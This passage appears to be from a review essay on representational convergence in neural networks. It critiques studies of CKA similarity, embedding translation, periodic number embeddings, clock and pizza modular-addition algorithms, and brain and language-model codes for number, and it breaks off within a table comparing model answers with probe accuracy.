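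Chance similarity could seriously inflate Usama and Chang's CKA scores, because they did not correct them by shuffling and used groups of only about 200 problems. By the formula for noise, two networks with 2,048 dimensions would score 0.91 by chance on 201 problems and 0.90 on 224, so the scores of 0.897 and 0.830 do not by themselves show that the networks are similar. The difference between the two scores is harder to attribute to chance, because the unequal group sizes would account for only about 0.01 of it. The neighbour score also differs, at 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, when chance would give less than 0.03.

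The result varies by subject:

| Kind of problem | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Arithmetic word problems | −0.122 |

Only two of the four subjects clearly show greater similarity on hard problems. The difference is negligible for common sense and reversed for arithmetic word problems, where CKA is 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The arithmetic result is what one would expect if number is the concept most likely to converge.

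Usama and Chang propose that models that succeed at arithmetic have to calculate alike because there are few correct ways to do it. They concede that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs testing. The way M priced ten coconuts is a reason to doubt it, because adding up groups of three is as correct as writing a zero after the 35. Alternatively, the easy word problems may be worded more plainly, so that models represent them similarly before doing any arithmetic. A researcher could test this by rewording the same sums, which would change the language but not the possible methods.

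### Shared information and untrained networks

Usama and Chang then asked whether models represent their own chances of success in the same way. They trained a linear probe on one model's activity to predict which problems that model would get right, and applied it to another model. The transferred probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. A better baseline is guessing the more common outcome for every problem, which would be correct 62.9% of the time. The probe beat this baseline by only about three points, although it was ahead in 78 of the 91 pairs.

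When Usama and Chang removed the information that the probe had used, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% changed on the 224 problems that at least ten had solved. They take this as evidence that the models share the information without using it. But the probe was so weak that it may have found little to remove. It is also unclear why a model would need information about whether its answer will be right in order to produce that answer. A child doesn't need to predict her mark before adding 16 and 21. A better test would be to look for shared information about the quantities in the problem and see whether changing it changes the answer.

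Usama and Chang also gave the same 800 problems to untrained models with random weights, and these were more alike than the trained ones. Average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, and the neighbour scores were 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Training seems to have made representations less similar, at least in these models.

Width could explain some of the high CKA but not the neighbour scores, which would be below 0.01 by chance. A more likely explanation is that the untrained networks receive the same text. Two problems that share many words will probably produce similar activity even in a network with random weights, so a problem will tend to have the same neighbours in all such networks. The shuffled baseline doesn't account for this similarity, which depends on both networks receiving the same problem. A score can therefore be far above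 the null baseline even if neither network has learned anything.

Huh and colleagues' modest score of 0.16 is therefore better evidence of learning than the much higher scores between language models. A photograph and its caption have no words or pixels in common, so two untrained networks would be unlikely to give them matching neighbours. The increase with capability is also evidence of learning, since random weights seem unlikely to produce it.

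### Translation without paired examples

If two networks have the same structure, we should be able to translate between their vectors without being told which ones correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text-embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. These models turn a passage into a single vector so that a computer can search for passages with similar meanings.

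For each pair of models, a translator was trained on a million vectors from each model, all from different passages, so it never received two vectors for the same text. It was trained to meet several requirements. Its output should be indistinguishable from the second model's real vectors to another network trained to tell them apart. Translating a vector into the second model's space and back should return the original. The translated vectors should also have the same inner products with each other as the originals.

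Jha and colleagues tested their translation method by translating a new passage's vector and finding the closest of 8,192 real vectors from the second model. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, the closest vector came from the same passage 82% to 100% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. Without translation the success rate was zero, because the models' coordinates are unrelated.

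The translator's success is stronger evidence than a high CKA because chance similarity can't produce it. The translator could use only the overall shape of the two clouds of vectors, so the clouds must have shared a good deal of structure. But it could also bend and stretch the space, so the two geometries need not be identical.

Jha and colleagues' results have several limits. In six of the twenty directions they tested, both models were built on a network called BERT, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The translators learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, and on medical records their accuracy between models with different underlying networks fell to between 1% and 60%. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, which had learned partly from images, ranged from 0% to 72%.

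Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result, and for the pair of models they examined most closely, dropping any one of the main requirements reduced accuracy to zero. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. The results on medical records are harder to attribute to unreliable training, because the same translators had worked on other text. They suggest that what the translators learned was partly specific to the setting. Matching two models' vectors also doesn't show whether a direction that changes one model's behaviour will do the same in the other.

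### Overlap in the training text

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because large language models learn from much the same web pages, encyclopedias and books. Two models may place "cat" near "dog" because cats and dogs are alike or because both models were trained on the same sentences about pets, and the neighbour score would be the same in either case.

Shuffling can't show why two networks are similar, because it destroys the match between them whatever caused it. A comparison with untrained networks can remove similarity that comes from the architecture or the wording of the test items, but not similarity that comes from training on the same documents. The derivation from co-occurrence doesn't identify the cause either, since it predicts convergence whether or not the networks share training documents.

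Comparing language models with vision models avoids some of this overlap, but people still chose what to photograph and wrote the captions to fit the pictures. Huh and colleagues mention a related worry, that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people and build them accordingly. These systems might then be similar even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

When two language models represent numbers similarly, it is particularly hard to rule out overlapping training text as the cause. If both models place 10 near 100, they may have learned something about quantity, or they may have been trained on the same pages, where round numbers appear in similar sentences. To tell which, a researcher has to control what each model is trained on and test whether the similarity remains when the texts don't overlap.

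## Experiments that vary the training data, the architecture or the task

To find out why two networks are alike, a researcher can train them from scratch and change one thing at a time. If two networks differ only in their training text, any difference between their representations must come from the text or from chance. Comparisons of finished language models can't isolate causes this way. The 16 models that Usama and Chang compared differed in training data, vocabulary, attention mechanism and fine-tuning, any of which could have made two of them more or less alike.

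Chance can have a large effect, because training starts from random weights. Park found substantial differences between networks that learned the same task from different starting weights, so a good experiment includes several networks of each kind. Training them is expensive, and researchers mostly use networks far smaller than current language models.

### Shared examples and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how many training examples each pair shared, from none to all. They used image classifiers, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and small language models. With few exceptions, CKA rose as the overlap grew.

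Overlapping documents therefore probably explain some of the similarity between large language models. But even the pairs of models with no training examples in common learned from the same kind of data, such as different passages of Shakespeare. Like two children who sell at different stalls in one market, they learned in similar settings, so comparing them can't show what happens when the settings differ. Li and colleagues also trained language models on different mixtures of collections, such as stories and computer code, and models with more collections in common were more alike. However, these models also had more documents in common, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing documents from the effect of learning from the same kind of data.

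To vary only the task, Li and colleagues gave all the networks the same images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit. In the pairs whose tasks overlapped least, one network named the shape and the other the digit, while in the pairs whose tasks overlapped most, both named the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA again rose with the overlap. But the number of possible labels also rose, from about ten to 800, and more detailed labels might make networks more alike whether or not they share a task. A useful control would be a pair of networks that both name only the shape.

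*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also reports convergence under a shared task. Networks that predict how a scene will change became more alike during training, although they started from different image-recognition models.

### A repeating pattern that may carry no digits

Fu and colleagues ask what makes networks represent one particular concept, number, in the same way. They study embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before it takes the surrounding text into account. To find repeating patterns, they go through the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to 999 in order and calculate

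F(ν) = (1/√N) × sum over n of e(n) × exp(−2πiνn)

where N is 1,000 and the frequency ν is one divided by the period. If F is much longer at ν = 1/10 than at nearby frequencies, the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

Such peaks appear at periods 2, 5 and 10 in plain counts of the numbers and in every examined model trained on ordinary text. These models included word vectors from the 2010s and transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

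To prove that a strong peak doesn't guarantee a readable last digit, Fu and colleagues use an embedding with only one dimension:

e(n) = A × (n mod 10) + B × ⌊n/10⌋

Here n mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is the number of tens. In this example, n runs from 0 to 99 and A is 1.

| Number | e(n) with B = 0.01 | e(n) with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 12 | 2.01 | 3 |
| 93 | 3.09 | 12 |
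| Average of all numbers ending in 3 | 3.045 | 7.5 |
| Average of all numbers ending in 4 | 4.045 | 8.5 |

With B = 0.01, numbers ending in 3 have values between 3.00 and 3.09 and those ending in 4 have values between 4.00 and 4.09, so a linear classifier can sort them by last digit perfectly. With B = 1, e(n) is the sum of the two digits, so 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the value 3. There are only 19 possible sums, and numbers with the same sum all end in different digits, so no classifier can get more than 19 of the 100 numbers right. Yet the periodic signal is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on the distances between the average values for each last digit, and consecutive averages are 1 apart in both.

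### Architecture and optimiser

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs with a running memory, like the LSTM's. AdamW and Muon are two optimisers, methods of adjusting the weights during training. The probe's score corrects for guessing. If the probe chooses among T groups,

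score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

| Network | Score for the last digit, AdamW | Score for the last digit, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | about 0 | not reported |

The LSTM's score is most fairly compared with the transformer's 72.1, since both networks were trained with AdamW. The LSTM was smaller, with 232 million parameters to the transformer's 320 million, but size probably isn't the main cause of its failure. Cutting it from twelve layers to four made no difference, while giving it residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised its score to 39. A fairly small change in architecture can therefore determine whether the last digit can be read from a network's embeddings.

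As with the Othello network, a probe can score low even when the information is present. The transformer trained with Muon scored 85.4 for the last digit, which means the probe was right about 87% of the time. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so the embeddings contain enough information to get that remainder right at least as often. But a probe trained directly on the remainder was right only about 71% of the time. It had to group numbers ending in 3 with numbers ending in 8, which a linear probe may be unable to do if other groups lie between them.

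### Changes to the training text

Fu and colleagues then trained the same transformer, always with Muon, while limiting what it could learn from the text. Two kinds of change restricted which tokens the network could use together without altering the text, and two others replaced the numbers in the text.

| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
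| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of four tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Each document's numbers replaced by a run of numbers from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one | about 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all these changes. Even the random replacement kept each number as common as before, so a network that predicts the next token must still learn that 10 is more common than 743. Its embeddings probably encode this difference in frequency, because these models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

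Reading a number's last digit requires more information than frequency. When numbers couldn't interact, the network could still learn which words surround them. For instance, "roughly" probably comes before 40 more often than before 43. When a run of numbers from elsewhere replaced the numbers in a document, the network could still learn which numbers follow each other, as in a list of 10, 20 and 30. The network got a moderate score with either source of information alone and a much better score with both.

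It is harder to say how much each source contributes, because each manipulation changes more than one thing. The researchers kept numbers apart by cutting the text midway between them, but this also left the network with less text around each number. Shorter windows contain fewer numbers. Swapping in numbers from elsewhere removes true associations with words but creates false ones.

The results partly support Huh and colleagues' derivation, in which co-occurrence determines a representation's geometry. Destroying co-occurrence made the last digit unreadable. But vectors that Fu and colleagues calculated from pointwise mutual information, the derivation's measure of co-occurrence, scored only 27.1, while the transformer scored 40.6 even when it could learn only which token follows which. A trained network's geometry evidently depends on how the network learns from co-occurrence as well as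 on the co-occurrence itself.

Fu and colleagues also trained two of the finished transformers further on addition. The one that had learned from ordinary text improved faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. This doesn't show that readable digits helped, because the second network also couldn't learn anything else that text conveys about numbers, such as their size.

### Networks that learn only addition

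In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. Each number up to 999 was a single token, and longer numbers consisted of groups of three digits. To add 654,321 and 123,987, a network has to produce these groups:

321 + 987 = 1,308, so the last group is 308, with 1 to carry

654 + 123 + 1 = 778, so the first group is 778

For the last group of digits, the network must drop the thousand, which means finding the remainder after division by 1,000. With either optimiser, all the networks that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits developed peaks at the expected periods, and probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly.

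Networks that learned only sums with totals up to 999 never had to drop a thousand. Their peaks varied with the optimiser and the random start, and the last digit could barely be read from their embeddings. One of them still learned to add pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, so a network can add correctly without a readable last digit.

The two tasks also differ in variety. There are only about 500,000 sums with totals up to 999, and training went through them about a thousand times. Fu and colleagues therefore trained networks on six-digit addition, splitting numbers into groups of three digits in one version and giving most numbers their own token in the other. Only the version with three-digit groups produced the peaks and readable digits. This supports their explanation, but the other version has up to a million tokens, each of which appears much less often in training.

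The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. Networks that learned addition in base 10 made the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 readable, and those that learned it in base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, none of the remainders tested became readable. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a network can split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2. Three bases are too few to confirm this explanation, but they do show that networks converge partly on a convention of writing, since a quantity is the same in any base.

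Larger language models may learn more than the base-ten convention. Base ten gives little help with remainders after division by 7. Probes couldn't read these remainders from GPT-2's embeddings, but they scored 84.4 on DeepSeek-V3's. The comparison is between finished models, so size is only one possible cause of the difference.

### Clocks and pizzas

Fu and colleagues' addition experiments mostly concern geometry. Researchers have compared procedures most closely in networks that learn modular addition, which drops multiples of a number n from the total. A clock does this with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers solve these problems. The networks placed each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to n. They then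 added the angles of the two numbers. Each network used several circles with different frequencies.

In the same year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second procedure. They called Nanda's procedure the clock and their own the pizza. With n = 12 and f = 1, the number 1 lies at 30 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The clock adds the angles and gets 120 degrees, the position of 4. The pizza adds the vectors instead:

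(0.87, 0.50) + (0, 1) = (0.87, 1.50)

This sum points to 60 degrees, halfway between the two numbers. On a clock, 7 and 9 also total 4, but their vector sum points in the opposite direction, to 240 degrees. Later layers therefore have to map both directions to the answer 4. The vectors for 1 and 7 cancel out, so the network must rely on circles with other frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues associated the pizza algorithm with transformers whose attention weights were fixed and equal, and the clock algorithm with those that could learn their attention weights. Both kinds of transformer had the same training data, so this looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis.

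Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that it isn't one. They examined a group of neurons in one of Zhong's own clock networks and found that the first layer after attention contained the pizza's sums of vectors. Across hundreds of networks trained to add with n = 59, the supposed clocks and pizzas were almost indistinguishable at this point. Another design, which joined the two numbers' vectors end to end, kept both positions separately in four dimensions:

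(cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b)

Adding the first entry to the third and the second to the fourth gives the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks all learn shapes from one family, made up of this four-dimensional shape and its linear projections.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for procedures, comparing what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem. Many numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and many leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Each frequency in a network likewise narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply, and several frequencies together identify one. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the activity of every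 neuron with simple waves without losing accuracy, which is good causal evidence that these networks use the waves to compute the answer.

Whether this counts as convergence depends on how closely the representations must match. A projection can discard information. For example, a linear probe could recover the first number from the four-dimensional shape but not from the pizza, where 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 are the same point. The later layers of deeper transformers also contained clock-like terms that McCracken and colleagues did not need to include when describing networks without attention.

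Networks can also follow the same procedure with different frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted circles from Zhong's two published networks, one with frequency 17 from the pizza network and one with frequency 21 from the clock network. With n = 59, the numbers next to 0 on the first circle are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. On the second they are 14 and 45. If one network used only the first circle and another used only the second, their embeddings would have a neighbour score of 0 for k = 2 and a CKA of exactly 0, although both networks would add in the same way. Real networks use several frequencies and may have some in common, but a low similarity score is still poor evidence that two networks calculate differently.

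*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes these frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that start with favourable random weights come to dominate during training.

### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues give a visible example of Braun and colleagues' point that networks with identical output can differ inside. They compare two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. The first draws a skull, and was bred by visitors to the website Picbreeder, who repeatedly chose pictures they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train the second network, which has the same layout, to draw the same skull.

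The two networks return the same colour for every pixel, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart, but they differ internally. In the bred network, the two sides of the picture match from the early layers onwards, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. The trained network matches the sides only in its final layer, and changing one of its weights distorts the picture.

The comparison doesn't show what causes the difference. In Picbreeder, people chose the pictures, the networks grew gradually, and symmetry appeared long before the skull. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters. They suggest that a language model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time may learn a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

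As evidence of such splitting, they report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This resembles the market children's difficulties, but it is weak evidence of separate procedures, because a single procedure would also fail if the model passed it the wrong numbers for the birds. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake.

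Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a consequence of the difference. They built a network by hand to calculate |x|, the size of x without its sign, using one weight to set the slope on both sides of zero. They then repeatedly trained it towards a new slope and back, using only positive values of x. Its performance on negative values fell much less than that of networks trained from scratch, and the Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with pictures. But the advantage depended on whether the changes suited the network's organisation, and too large a change in slope could destroy the advantage.

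For arithmetic, this suggests that practising sums about coins could make a network better at sums about onions if it has one adding procedure, but might make it worse if it has two. However, gradient descent doesn't always split one procedure into two. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when several independent processes generated the training sequences, transformers represented each process separately, even when they had enough dimensions to represent all of them jointly.

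### Which differences in data break convergence

The repeating pattern is the hardest feature to remove from models that learn from ordinary text. But all of Fu and colleagues' changes to the text kept the numbers about as common as before, so they didn't test what happens when how common each number is changes. This could well differ between settings. For example, market prices often end in 0 or 5, while a textbook may use every digit about equally often. Networks trained on the two might not even have the same peaks.

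The finer geometry is more easily disrupted. The last digit can no longer be read from a network's representations when numbers stop appearing with their usual words and with each other, even if every number stays equally common. Networks are usually less alike when their training documents overlap less, but this is a matter of degree. Two networks trained on separate samples of market talk should still represent numbers similarly, because the samples would have nearly the same statistics.

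There is much less evidence about procedures. The modular-addition studies varied the architecture and the random initialization, but every network learned the same kind of sum. They suggest that networks can learn broadly similar procedures even when their internal geometry differs, but not that they would do so when trained on different data. Fu and colleagues varied the data in their addition experiments, but they examined embeddings and accuracy, not the steps of the calculation.

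A direct test would be to train several copies of one network on market talk and several on textbooks, with no shared documents and equal numbers of sums. Researchers could first compare how often each number occurs in the two sets of documents, then compare the geometry of the embeddings, and then use causal interventions to compare how the networks add. If only the geometry differed, the networks would have learned the same arithmetic but encoded it differently. If the procedures differed too, the networks would resemble M, who added up groups of coconuts at the stall but carried digits on paper.

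## One internal code for number or several, in brains and in language models

M's answers at the stall and on paper can't show whether M's brain coded the number 35 the same way both times. Recordings from inside a learner are better evidence. Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity while people see a number as dots, as a digit or as a word, and machine-learning researchers have compared a language model's vectors for the same number in different sentences. A learner with a single code should be able to do the same things with a number in any format, whereas a learner with several codes also has to translate between them.

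### Three codes for number

In his 1992 triple-code model, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people have three codes for number and use them for different tasks.

| Code | What "fifteen" looks like in it | Main uses | Brain region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | The digits 15 | Calculating with several digits | Underside of the back of the brain, on both sides |
| Verbal | The word "fifteen" | Counting, recalling facts such as 3 × 5 | Language areas on the left |
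| Magnitude | A position on a mental number line | Comparing and estimating | Intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe |

Only the magnitude code is the same whatever the format. In a rival model by Michael McCloskey, people convert every number into one abstract code before doing anything with it. As Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025), in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, explain, this code consists of powers of ten, so "1989" and the same number in words both become

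{1}10³, {9}10², {8}10¹, {9}10⁰

Jamie Campbell and colleagues take the opposite view, that people have separate codes for different formats and no abstract code at all.

The triple-code model fits the idea that M has one concept of number and two procedures. M could have used the verbal code to count up to 140 at the stall and the visual code to carry digits on paper, with one magnitude code underlying both. M would also know from the magnitude code that 200 is more than 140, if M thought to compare them.

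### The dispute over abstract codes

The main evidence for a shared magnitude code is that people respond in similar ways to numbers in different formats, such as digits and words. They take longer to decide that 8 is larger than 6 than to decide that 8 is larger than 2, and this distance effect is about as strong for words as for digits. In brain scans, activity in the intraparietal sulcus also varies with numerical distance in both formats.

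In *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009) argue that this evidence is weak. They call a code abstract only if the same neurons respond to a quantity regardless of its format. Different groups of neurons could produce the same behaviour, and a typical scan couldn't tell them apart, because the smallest region it measures contains about 1.25 million neurons. An experiment that finds no difference between formats may have been too insensitive to detect one.

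They then collect studies in which the format did matter. In one, people saw two numerals, such as a large 2 beside a small 4, and judged which was physically larger while trying to ignore what the numerals meant. The meaning interfered when the numerals were digits or Japanese Kanji characters, but not when they were in Kana, the script that spells out sounds.

Other studies used adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less to something that repeats. When people saw pairs of numbers in a scanner, the right intraparietal sulcus adapted to a repeated quantity only if both numbers were digits. It did not adapt when 8 followed "eight", which suggests that different neurons handled the digit and the word. In another experiment, people watched the digit 7 appear repeatedly for 45 seconds, then compared pairs of numbers while magnetic pulses disrupted the left intraparietal sulcus. The pulses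 affected their responses to digits, especially 7, but not to number words. When people had adapted to a word instead, the pattern reversed.

Guy Orban's reply, published with the article, undermines the adaptation experiments. Some neurons in monkeys respond equally strongly to a picture of a pig and a picture of a hammer. Their response drops when a second pig follows the first, but it drops much less, or not at all, when a hammer follows a pig. A neuron can therefore respond to two things without adapting from one to the other, so the scanner result doesn't show that "eight" and 8 activate different neurons. Orban makes the same objection to the experiment with magnetic pulses.

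Recordings from single neurons in monkeys don't depend on adaptation. Diester and Nieder spent months teaching two monkeys to match the digits 1 to 4 with numbers of dots. The monkeys did about equally well with both formats, yet hardly any of the neurons recorded in the parietal lobe responded to a number in both, though some in the prefrontal cortex did. The parietal result is better evidence for separate codes, although Orban points out that people may have abstract codes that monkeys lack.

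Cantlon, Cordes and colleagues doubt that any brain could meet the demand for identical neurons. They also point out that infants and animals can match the number of things they see with the number of sounds they hear, without symbols or instructions. This is a problem for Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's view that people have separate codes by default and link them only when a task requires it. *Are non-abstract brain representations of number developmentally plausible?* (2009) objects that their view doesn't explain how children would build a separate code for each format.

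Both sides accept that adults can treat 8 and "eight" as the same quantity, but they disagree about whether the shared code is always active or arises only when needed. If it arises only when needed, as Cohen Kadosh and Walsh argue, an experiment that has children compare a price with a written number could create the link it is meant to detect.

The format also affects calculation. Campbell and Metcalfe report that educated adults are slower and make more mistakes on "four + five" than on 4 + 5. With words, they also report counting or splitting up the numbers, instead of recalling the answer, up to 50% more often. The market children also changed their methods when they moved to paper. Calculation depends on the objects involved too. The words "tulips" and "daisies", which are both flowers, brought addition facts to mind automatically, but "hens" and "radios" didn't.

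### Single neurons for dots and digits

*Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) recorded 585 neurons in nine patients with a history of epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. The patients added and subtracted small numbers, shown as dots in half the trials and as digits in the other half.

About 16% of the neurons (92) responded selectively to numbers of dots, and 3% (16) responded selectively to digits. Only six did both, so Kutter and colleagues conclude that two largely separate groups of neurons represent the two formats. But the overlap is small mainly because few neurons responded to digits. Those six are more than a third of the digit neurons, whereas chance would give two or three. Four of the six also preferred the same number in both formats, although the correlation wasn't significant in such a small sample.

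The dot neurons also responded somewhat to neighbouring numbers, which fits people's approximate sense of quantity, while the digit neurons were more selective. A classifier identified which of five numbers a patient had seen with 66% accuracy from the dot neurons and 39% from the digit neurons, compared with 20% for guessing. A more direct test of a shared code would be to train a classifier on dots and test it on digits, using the same neurons for both.

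These neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, and probably received their information about number from elsewhere, so they can't settle a dispute about the parietal lobe. In brain scans of seven people, however, *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* (2023) found that only one of several maps tuned to numbers of dots also responded to digits.

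Codes for operations may depend less on format than codes for numbers do. In the 2018 recordings, about 2% of neurons distinguished addition from subtraction whether the instruction was a word or a symbol. *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain* (Kutter, Boström and colleagues, 2022) also reports abstract codes for the two operations. A brain could thus use separate codes for numbers in different formats but a shared code for the operation.

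### How number words affect children's arithmetic

If people have several codes for number, learning in one may affect what they can do in another. Göbel and colleagues review evidence that the structure of number words affects how children learn about quantity. Mandarin- and English-speaking preschoolers count equally well up to ten, but the Mandarin speakers, whose word for eleven means "ten one", do better between ten and twenty.

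In another study, researchers asked children for 32 objects, which they could take singly or in sets of ten. Korean-speaking children, whose number words are similarly regular, took three sets of ten and two single objects, while English-speaking children of the same age mostly counted out single objects.

Countries also differ in how parents and schools teach counting, so language may not be the only cause. One study reduced this problem by comparing children in the same school system who all spoke Chinese at home but learned to count at school in either Chinese or English. The language of teaching affected counting backwards and a test of number skills, but not counting forwards or understanding place value. This supports the idea that number words have a limited influence. The triple-code model doesn't specify how the structure of number words matters, so it makes no explicit prediction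 about this influence.

### The numbers one to nine in a language model

A language model can also have several codes for the same number. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared models' vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks that included stating a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing numbers, adding, multiplying, naming the next number and saying whether a number is odd. Each task had five sentences, and the vectors came from the number's position in the sentence, three quarters of the way through the network.

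Hu and colleagues used three scores to compare the tasks. The results for the last two come from Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics.

| Score | What it measures | Result | Score with the numbers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes disparity | How badly two tasks' arrangements of the nine numbers fit after rotation and scaling (0 is a perfect fit) | About 0.01 | 0.077 to 0.273 |
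| Subspace overlap | How much of one task's variation lies along the main directions of another's | Mostly under 0.2 | Not reported |
| SVCCA | How strongly two tasks' vectors correlate after the best linear mapping | Mostly 0.80 to 0.90 | Not reported |

They conclude that the numbers keep the same relations to one another across tasks, but each task occupies its own subspace, or set of directions.

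The shared relations are clearly not due to chance, but shuffling is an easy test to pass. Nine points in the right order along a smooth curve will fit another such curve much better than a shuffled one. The letters A to I might fit the numbers almost as well, in which case the score would reflect a fixed order more than quantity. The network also receives the same initial vector for every "3", and each layer adds to what is already there. Some of the similarity could therefore remain even if the network did nothing with the number, and testing an untrained copy would show how much.

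The SVCCA scores are harder to interpret. With nine numbers and five sentences, there are 45 vectors for each task. SVCCA first reduces these to k main dimensions, and for two sets of pure noise the average squared correlation would then be about

k / (45 − 1)

Hu and colleagues set k to the average number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance. If k were 20, noise would give an average correlation of about 0.60, and if k were 30, about 0.77. Scores of 0.80 to 0.90 may therefore be far above chance or only slightly above it, depending on k.

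Low overlap between tasks also has to be compared with chance. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so two random sets of 20 directions would have an overlap of less than 0.01. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore well above chance, though low compared with 1. Each task also had its own wording, so the separate subspaces may reflect differences between the sentences as much as differences between the tasks. Measuring the overlap between two sets of sentences about the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

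Hu and colleagues also found that the direction separating odd from even numbers is almost perpendicular to the direction for size (88.8 degrees), while the direction separating primes from composites is at 68.8 degrees to it. The choice of numbers might explain this difference. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so parity is uncorrelated with size. The primes tend to be smaller than the composites, averaging 4.25 against 6.75.

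The models placed digits and number words in different regions but arranged the two sets similarly. Hu and colleagues consider the separation contrary to the Platonic hypothesis. However, that hypothesis is about whether different networks arrange the same items alike, and two networks could do that while both keeping digits and words apart.

### One quantity in two notations

In scientific notation, 570 is 5.7 × 10². Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested whether models represent a number's size the same way in both notations. They trained linear probes on seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the logarithm of each number.

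For Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation had a median error of 2.3%. But a probe trained only on decimals explained just 56% of the variation among numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% of the variation among decimals. The median error rose to 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in such papers and that the model may represent these roles in different subspaces.

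The three probes don't establish whether the model has one code or two, although the first suggests one and the other two suggest two. A hypothetical network with two dimensions shows why. Let m be the logarithm of a number.

| | Decimal | Scientific notation | Probe trained on both | Probe trained on decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | (m, 0) | (0, m) | Adds the entries and reads m from both | Reads the first entry, which is 0 in scientific notation |
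| Partly shared code | (m, m) | (m, 0) | Reads m from the first entry in both | May average the entries, which gives m/2 in scientific notation |

A probe can therefore combine two separate codes or miss a shared one. It can miss a shared code because training on decimals alone doesn't determine whether it relies on the first entry or the second. Yuchi and colleagues similarly note that a single notation doesn't determine which of many possible solutions a probe will learn. To find out whether a model uses one code, a researcher would have to change the activity along the supposedly shared direction and see whether answers changed in both notations.

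### When the right answer is inside but doesn't come out

Yuchi and colleagues then gave each model one worked example and asked it which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The table compares the models' answers with those of a linear probe trained on their internal activity.

| Model | Model's answer correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 98% |
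| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% |

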